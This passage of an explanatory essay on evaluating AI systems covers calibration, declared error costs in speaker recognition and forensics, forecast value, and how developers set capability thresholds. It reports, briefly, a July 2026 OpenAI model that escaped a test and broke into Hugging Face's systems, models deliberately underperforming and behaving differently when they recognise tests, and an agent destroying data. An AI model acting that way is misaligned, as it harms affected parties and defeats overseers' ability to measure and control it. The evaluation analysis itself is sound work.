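Checking calibration would reveal a change in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. But it doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference, so a useful model must lose some calibration.

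The proofs cover a simple case where doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model adds one yes-or-no feature. The general point doesn't depend on those assumptions, since accuracy alone never shows what would have happened under another treatment. The best test is a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

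The sepsis studies have a milder form of the problem. In the four health systems, the new version was already sending alerts. An alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis used to score the model, so a false alarm could be counted as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch, which suggests this effect was small. The Boston hospitals avoided it by running the model without showing anyone its scores.

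### Declared costs in speaker recognition

Speaker recognition software decides whether a certain person is talking in a recording. The US standards agency has tested such systems since 1996, and its method makes the costs explicit. Before anyone submits results, NIST (2024) publishes the cost of a miss, the cost of a false alarm and the assumed share of recordings in which the target person speaks, called the *prior*. The *detection cost function* combines them:

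detection cost = cost of a miss × prior × miss rate + cost of a false alarm × (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate.

In the 2024 round, both errors cost 1, and the prior was 1% in one calculation and 0.5% in another. NIST then divides the result by the cost of the best system that never listens to the recordings, which here is one that always says no. At a prior of 1%, this leaves

normalised cost = miss rate + 99 × false-alarm rate.

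A system that misses 5% of targets and wrongly accepts 1% of other people scores 0.05 + 0.99, or 1.04. A system that always says no scores 1, so the first system is worse for the declared purpose than one that always says no, although both of its error rates look low.

The factor depends only on the combination of the prior and how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. It would also be 99 if the target spoke in half of the recordings and a false alarm were 99 times as bad as a miss. If the two errors are equally bad and the prior is 0.5%, the factor is 199. The final score averages the results for factors of 99 and 199. It also averages over groups of recordings, such as those of men and those of women, so that a common type of recording can't dominate.

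NIST sets the thresholds, and participants submit the logarithm of a *likelihood ratio* for each recording. The ratio is how many times more probable the recording is if the target is speaking than if someone else is. NIST accepts the claim if the ratio exceeds 99 or 199. It also calculates the lowest cost that any threshold could have achieved. The difference between this and the actual cost shows how much the system loses through poor calibration.

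The rules also bar teams from listening to the test recordings, which come without the answers, and from advertising their rank. Eleven teams took part, according to Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*. The cost parameters changed for that round, so its scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones.

A developer who doesn't know how customers will use a system needs something less specific. Brümmer and du Preez (2006), in *Application-independent evaluation of speaker detection*, proposed a *log-likelihood-ratio cost*, which they interpret as an expected cost over a range of applications. With r as the stated likelihood ratio, the cost is half the sum of two averages:

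- the average of log₂(1 + 1/r) over recordings of the target
- the average of log₂(1 + r) over recordings of other people.

A likelihood ratio of 9 receives a penalty of 0.15 if the target is speaking and 3.3 if not. A system that always answers 1, which favours neither side, receives a penalty of exactly 1. The measure is log loss on a test in which both outcomes have equal weight, so it gives a lot of weight to extreme cost ratios.

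A NIST presentation calls the measure "application independent", which could mislead a buyer with one application in mind. Take two hypothetical systems:

| | Ratio for the target | Ratio for other people | Log-likelihood-ratio cost | Normalised detection cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System J | Always 50 | Always 1/50 | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| System K | 1,000 in 80% of recordings, 1/5 in the rest | Always 1/5 | 0.39 | 0.2 |

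J separates the voices perfectly, but its likelihood ratios never reach 99, so under the declared costs it rejects everyone. K misses a fifth of the targets and raises no false alarms. J does better than K on average over applications but worse on the declared one. Recalibrating J would make it the better system on both measures, so the lowest possible cost is worth reporting alongside the actual one.

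### Inconclusive findings in forensic science

A firearms examiner compares marks on two cartridge cases and reports that they came from the same gun, that they came from different guns, or that the comparison is inconclusive. Researchers measure error rates by giving examiners pairs of known origin, but disagree about how to treat inconclusive answers.

Suppose examiners compare 1,000 pairs from different guns. They correctly report different guns for 635 pairs, wrongly report the same gun for five, and call 360 inconclusive.

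| Treatment of inconclusive findings | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| In the total, but not as errors | 5/1,000 | 0.5% |
| Left out | 5/640 | 0.8% |
| Counted as errors | 365/1,000 | 36.5% |

According to *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (2025), the first reports of forensic black box studies often include inconclusive findings in the total but don't count them as errors. Arkes and Koehler argue that researchers may ignore inconclusive findings, while Dror, Scurich and others regard them as potential errors.

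The hypothetical numbers resemble real ones. When 228 trained US examiners compared cartridge cases, more than 99% of their definite answers were correct. When inconclusive findings were included in the total, the examiners correctly classified 93.4% of the pairs from the same gun but only 63.5% of those from different guns.

Counting inconclusive findings in the total but never as errors is the hardest convention to defend, because an examiner can get a perfect score by never giving a definite answer. Counting them all as errors is too harsh when the marks are too damaged for anyone to judge. If nearly every examiner calls the same pair inconclusive, the marks are probably too poor to judge, but if half of them reach a correct conclusion, the others missed something they could have seen. Local custom also affects the share of inconclusive findings, which differs sharply between regions with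 different norms for training and reporting.

An inconclusive finding is evidence too. In the cartridge-case figures, examiners gave this answer for about 36% of pairs from different guns and about 6% of pairs from the same gun. It was therefore about six times as likely if the guns were different, which favours the defendant. A court told only "inconclusive" and an error rate below 1% won't know that. The ratio may differ for other examiners or for worse marks, so it has to come from similar cases.

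Forensic science leaders at NIST recommend that analysts report whether they followed an approved method and how that method performed on samples resembling the evidence in the case. The Texas Forensic Science Commission supports this. A table that counts identifications, exclusions and inconclusive answers separately for same-source and different-source pairs would let readers calculate whichever error rate they need. Reporting a language model's abstentions separately from its errors has the same benefit.

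Examiners may also behave differently in a test. Undark (2026) reports that examiners in Houston called more comparisons inconclusive when they knew they were being tested, so an announced test could understate how often they give wrong answers in ordinary work. Hiding test items among real cases avoids this, but it is expensive and the laboratory has to make the fake cases convincing.

### Consistency, quality and value in weather forecasting

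In 1993, the meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished three things people mean by a good forecast. *Consistency* is agreement between the forecast and what the forecaster believes. *Quality* is agreement between forecasts and the weather that follows. *Value* is the benefit people gain from using the forecasts.

A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30% but says 60% to avoid complaints if it rains is being inconsistent. Proper scoring rules are designed to remove the reward for this. A forecaster who reports what they believe can still be wrong, which is a failure of quality.

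A high-quality forecast isn't always valuable to the person using it. Suppose a fruit grower can protect an orchard from frost for a tenth of what a frost would cost. If the forecast chance of frost varies between 20% and 60% during a cold month, the grower should protect the trees every night, so the forecast doesn't affect the decision, however well calibrated it is. A neighbour whose protection costs 40% of the loss can use the same forecasts to skip protection on nights when the chance of frost is below 40%.

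The medical cases fit this distinction. Epic's first model had an AUC of 0.87 over the whole stay, but much of that came from predicting what doctors already suspected. The radiotherapy model's quality went up while its value was negative. Net benefit is closer to value than AUC is, but it still relies on the assumptions that users act on the predictions and that acting has the expected effect. Testing those assumptions requires comparing outcomes with and without the model.

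Consistency is harder to check in a language model than in a forecaster, who can say privately what the real estimate was. The internal probes described earlier suggest that some models contain information that their stated confidence does not reflect.

### What carries over to general-purpose AI

Of these fields' practices, stating the penalties for errors is the easiest to apply to AI evaluation. The open rubric that Kalai and colleagues proposed for language models in 2025 sets a penalty for wrong answers, as the detection cost function does for false alarms. Terven and colleagues' 2026 score, which is averaged over all confidence targets, corresponds to the log-likelihood-ratio cost. Unlike the speaker recognition teams, a language model has to apply the rule from its prompt, and the evidence that models do this accurately is weak.

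The Rogan–Gladen correction, which Lee and colleagues applied to language-model graders in 2025, also came from medicine. Its main weakness is a problem there too, because a test's sensitivity can vary between groups of patients.

Independent data are harder to get for a language model because it may have read a public benchmark, whereas a sepsis model can't have memorised next year's patients. ConfidenceBench (2026) addresses this by using private questions. The definition of success also has to be independent. METR used an independent definition in 2026 by having maintainers review AI-written patches. Like the Michigan researchers, it kept the system the same and changed what counted as a correct result, and the scores fell sharply.

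METR's early-2025 study of open-source developers is the closest equivalent, for measuring value, to the trial that van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend. For each task, METR randomly assigned whether the developers could use AI. Such trials are slow, and the tools may be out of date by the time the results appear.

This is a general problem with copying medicine, because AI products change quickly. The independent test of Epic's first model came three years after its release, and the four-system test of the second came four years after. Developers now replace leading language models within months, and a change to the prompt or tools can alter a system's behaviour even when the model stays the same. An evaluator checking systems after release therefore needs a fixed set of private tasks and graders ready to rerun on each version.

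Medicine's methods also assume one defined outcome. Sepsis is hard to define, and the choice of definition contributed to a gap of at least 0.13 in AUC, but everyone agreed that the model should predict sepsis. A general-purpose model writes letters, code and medical advice, and "correct" means something different for each. To apply most of Van Calster and colleagues' measures, someone must first pick a yes-or-no event and obtain a probability for it.

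A developer also can't list next year's requests to a chatbot the way a hospital can list every adult it admitted last year. Even with such a list, rare failures would be hard to study. Van Calster and colleagues cite early recommendations to include at least 100 to 200 cases of the less common outcome. If an AI agent destroys data in one request out of 1,000, a random sample would need 100,000 to 200,000 requests to contain that many failures.

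These obstacles are smaller when the claim is narrow. For example, a hospital that uses a language model to flag possible sepsis in nurses' notes has a defined outcome and a known set of patients, and it can refuse to install a new version until its staff have tested it. It can run the model for a few months without showing clinicians the results, choose its own threshold for flagging, and draw all the plots recommended in the medical guidance.

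## What score should trigger a decision about the system?

Suppose a developer must decide whether to release a model that might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks. The developer could make two mistakes, restricting a harmless model or clearing a dangerous one. If clearing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as restricting a harmless one, the rule for acting on single predictions applies to the whole system, with c = 1/21. The developer should restrict the model once the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. Kaur states the same rule in terms of odds, saying the developer should release the model only if the odds of danger are 1 to 20 or lower.

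An evaluation produces a score, though, and the developer still has to work out what that score implies about the probability of danger.

### A test with 20 tasks

Suppose the test has 20 independent tasks. A true success rate of 50% counts as dangerous and 30% doesn't. The developer chooses a number of tasks as the trigger and restricts any model that solves at least that many.

| Trigger | Chance of missing the dangerous model | Chance of restricting the harmless one |
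|---|---|---|
| 5 successes | 1% | 76% |
| 7 | 6% | 39% |
| 8 | 13% | 23% |
| 10 | 41% | 5% |

A model that succeeds half the time in the long run will often solve only eight or nine of the 20 tasks, and so fall short of a trigger set at 10.

The best trigger depends on the costs and on how likely danger seemed before the test. Each solved task multiplies the odds of danger by 0.5/0.3, and each failed task multiplies them by 0.5/0.7, so seven successes and 13 failures multiply them by 0.45. For a developer who started with a 10% probability of danger, that result lowers the probability to almost exactly 1/21, the break-even point for these costs, so triggers of 7 and 8 are equally good. The best trigger is 5 for a developer who started at 50% and 8 for one who started at 5%. With these costs, a trigger of 10 makes sense only for someone who was already at least 98% sure that the model was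 harmless.

More tasks reduce both errors. With 50 tasks and a trigger of 20, the developer misses the dangerous model 6% of the time and restricts the harmless one 8% of the time. With 100 tasks and a trigger of 40, both figures are about 2%. If a needless restriction costs $10 million and the initial probability of danger is 10%, going from 20 tasks to 100 saves about $4 million on average. (Variants of the same 20 tasks would save much less, for the reasons given in the discussion of error bars.)

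The trigger should also depend on what happens when a model reaches it. If the only result is further tests, which cost a tenth as much as a needless restriction and reliably give the right answer, a miss is about 200 times as bad as a false alarm. The developer who started at 10% should then lower the trigger from 7 to 5. It makes sense to screen models with a cheap test and a low trigger, then more carefully examine those that reach it.

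### When the test understates ability

These error rates assume that the model shows its full ability. If poor prompting or missing tools make the dangerous model succeed on only 40% of tasks instead of 50%, a trigger of 7 misses it 25% of the time instead of 6%. A bigger test makes this worse. With 100 tasks and a trigger of 40, the same drop raises the chance of a miss from 2% to 46%.

Progress between tests causes a similar problem. A model that succeeds 40% of the time today may reach 50% next month because someone builds better tools for it. To flag it now, the developer needs an early-warning margin like Google DeepMind's, with the trigger set below the dangerous level. On the 20-task test, a trigger of 5 would flag a model with a 40% success rate 95% of the time, but it would also flag one with a 30% success rate 76% of the time. That margin is acceptable if a false alarm only leads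 to more testing. Otherwise, it may be better to test more often.

### What zero failures prove

Safety tests often find no harmful outputs. If a model's true rate of harmful outputs were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean result in 300 trials therefore supports a rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the limit is three divided by the number of trials, so supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. As with the AdvBench prompts, these limits hold only for the population that the trials came from.

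That may not be reassuring enough, because at a million requests a day, a rate of 1% means 10,000 harmful outputs a day. For very rare harms, the required number of trials is impractical. To support a claim that their death rate is below one per 100 million miles, self-driving cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death. Lin and colleagues likewise estimate that demonstrating differences in severe outcomes would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

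A developer making a decision may need more trials than the 95% limit suggests. Suppose the harmful-output rate is either an unacceptable 1% or a tolerable 0.5%, and both seem equally likely. Each clean trial multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.99/0.995, which is barely below 1. Using Kaur's method, the developer would need 595 clean trials to lower those odds to 1 to 20. If the rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, the developer would need about 6,000.

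Skilled attackers can provide the same evidence with far fewer attempts. In an illustrative case from Kaur, a testing campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. Each failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, so two independent failures lower even odds to below 1 to 20. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of safe models, it would take eight independent failures to get below 1 to 20.

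Evaluators therefore need to know how often their methods succeed against each kind of model. Kaur recommends trying the method on a model known to have the dangerous ability, and warns against counting each attempt as a separate trial. If an expert makes 100 attempts and adapts each one to the last response, all 100 count as one trial.

### Where the line comes from

The 20-task example assumed that a 50% success rate is dangerous. Exam boards have to choose a similar threshold when they set a pass mark, and many use a method that the psychologist William Angoff described in 1971. Experts imagine a minimally competent candidate and estimate that person's chance of getting each item right. The sum of the estimates is the pass mark.

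For a cyberattack test, the experts would imagine a borderline system, the least capable one that could give an attacker serious help. They might give it an 80% chance of solving each of eight easy tasks, 40% for each of eight medium ones and 10% for each of four hard ones, which makes its average score 10 out of 20. The trigger has to be lower than 10, because a borderline system would score below 10 about 40% of the time.

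The Angoff method requires experts to state their assumptions task by task, which makes disagreements easier to find. But people struggle to imagine a borderline candidate, and their estimates can differ widely. Panels often discuss their estimates and revise them after seeing how real candidates did. A borderline AI system is even harder to imagine because it may solve the hard tasks and fail the easy ones.

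Evaluators can avoid some of this guesswork by testing people on the same tasks. If professional penetration testers, who break into networks to find weaknesses, solve 14 of the 20 tasks on average and computer science students solve six, a threshold near 10 separates the groups. This method assumes that a model with a professional's score could also do the rest of a professional's job. A randomised trial avoids that assumption by giving some novices the model and others only ordinary tools, then comparing what they achieve. Such trials are slow, and for the most dangerous tasks, participants have to work on a harmless substitute.

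Comparisons with people need a fixed baseline. If each new model were compared only with the previous one, small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any release looking alarming. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) avoids this in its biological and chemical category by measuring a model's help against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for novel weapons.

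### Thresholds in the developers' own frameworks

Both documents define most of their thresholds in words.

| Threshold | What the system can do | Number in the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training | None |
| Anthropic: automated research | Replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Cost within a factor of five, or twice the baseline rate of progress |
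| OpenAI: cybersecurity, High | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | None |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | None |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, Critical | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or greatly speed up new models | One generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

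None of these numbers is a test score. Anthropic's doubling is a doubling of the pace of progress, which the company measures as a multiple. If the baseline is a ninefold gain per year, doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain per year, because two years of ordinary progress (9 × 9) would happen in one.

Companies also differ in what they do when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and during development of a model at the Critical level. If it hasn't yet specified adequate safeguards for a Critical model, its framework requires it to halt further development. At its automated-research threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work, monitor the logs with AI and have outsiders review its risk reports. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but doesn't promise to follow them if other companies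 don't. A higher threshold is easier to justify when crossing it would halt development than when it would lead to more monitoring.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also describes its "critical capability levels" in words. A model reaches one of these levels if it can help with cyberattacks enough to cause severe additional harm. The company pairs the levels with early-warning tests, whose alert thresholds include a safety margin.

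OpenAI does use test scores, but at an earlier stage. It sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated tests, but its framework doesn't give their values. An internal Safety Advisory Group considers the results alongside other evidence and can ask for a deeper investigation, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. The group then makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

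To reduce the risk of understating a model's ability, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best available tools. It still treats the result as a lower bound. If a model might be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI either finds a way around that or uses a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy had a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the threshold. The company dropped the figure in 2024, explaining that the science wasn't mature enough to determine how big a buffer should be. It replaced the buffer with general requirements to match the effort real adversaries would make and to estimate informally how much future improvements would add.

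### Two crossings in 2026

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Experts quoted by Fortune (2026) disagreed about whether this met OpenAI's definition of Critical, and both readings were defensible because the threshold was defined only in words. One thought the model might have to find a more severe kind of flaw to qualify. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network replied, in effect, that if such an attack doesn't qualify, OpenAI should explain what does.

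The company acted sooner with its next model, Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability. It restricted the model's network access and paused any work on Astra that didn't meet the stricter security rules. By 1 September it had more evidence, and it declared the threshold met in *Path to Astra*.

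The 1/21 rule recommends acting before the evidence is conclusive, and in this case the precaution was justified. But "cannot rule out" could mean a probability of 2% or 40%, so outsiders can't tell how cautious the company was. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic has a numerical threshold for automated research, but people still disagreed about whether the company had crossed it. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR had access to a private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the threshold,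 though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wasn't involved in the review, concluded from its published findings that it had.

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. The estimate of Anthropic's acceleration on Epoch's index, for example, had an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. If missing the threshold is much worse than acting too early, a developer in this position should act without waiting to settle the argument.

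On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that the company observes or expects. Forecasting is sensible because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. However, the filing doesn't identify the future models or include the amount of acceleration Anthropic expects, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

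### Fixed numbers or judgement

The main argument for a fixed number is that it limits what a developer can do when the result is inconvenient. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Mowshowitz expects that a lab whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way will change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. He wants labs to honour thresholds even then.

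Anthropic revised its research threshold in July 2026. Under the new wording, the threshold isn't met if other factors slow research down as much as AI speeds it up. The company's reason is that the threshold should capture progress that feeds on itself, which a constant overall pace doesn't show. This is a fair point, but the change also makes the threshold harder to cross, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a developer is clarifying a rule or weakening it.

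*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calls for more concrete thresholds, set in advance, and for independent bodies to decide whether a model has crossed them. It points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category for which the GPT-5.5 system card listed no outside evaluators. Even a precise threshold offers little protection if the company selling the model also chooses and grades the test.

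The argument for relying on judgement is that tests go out of date. When Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests in 2024, it argued that they could miss new risks or raise alarms when risk was still well below a worrying level, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. A fixed score is also easy to misread if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

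But judgement can rest on weak evidence. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top scores on most of its autonomy tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company's conclusion about the models' research ability therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. These employees knew how the model performed in real research, which the tests no longer measured well, but the sample was small and they were judging their own employer's model.

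Developers can combine the two by using the score to set the default action. In the 20-task example, seven or more successes would automatically trigger provisional restrictions and further testing. Experts could also restrict a model that scored lower if other evidence worried them. To lift the automatic restrictions, they would have to publish their reasons and convince an outside reviewer. Experts could then add caution more easily than they could remove it, which suits a case where a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a needless restriction.

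This arrangement needs new tests as models improve. Once every model solves 18 of the 20 tasks, the trigger no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones, and people will be tempted to approve each new model without a closer look. The developer should have a harder test ready before that happens, with its trigger already set.
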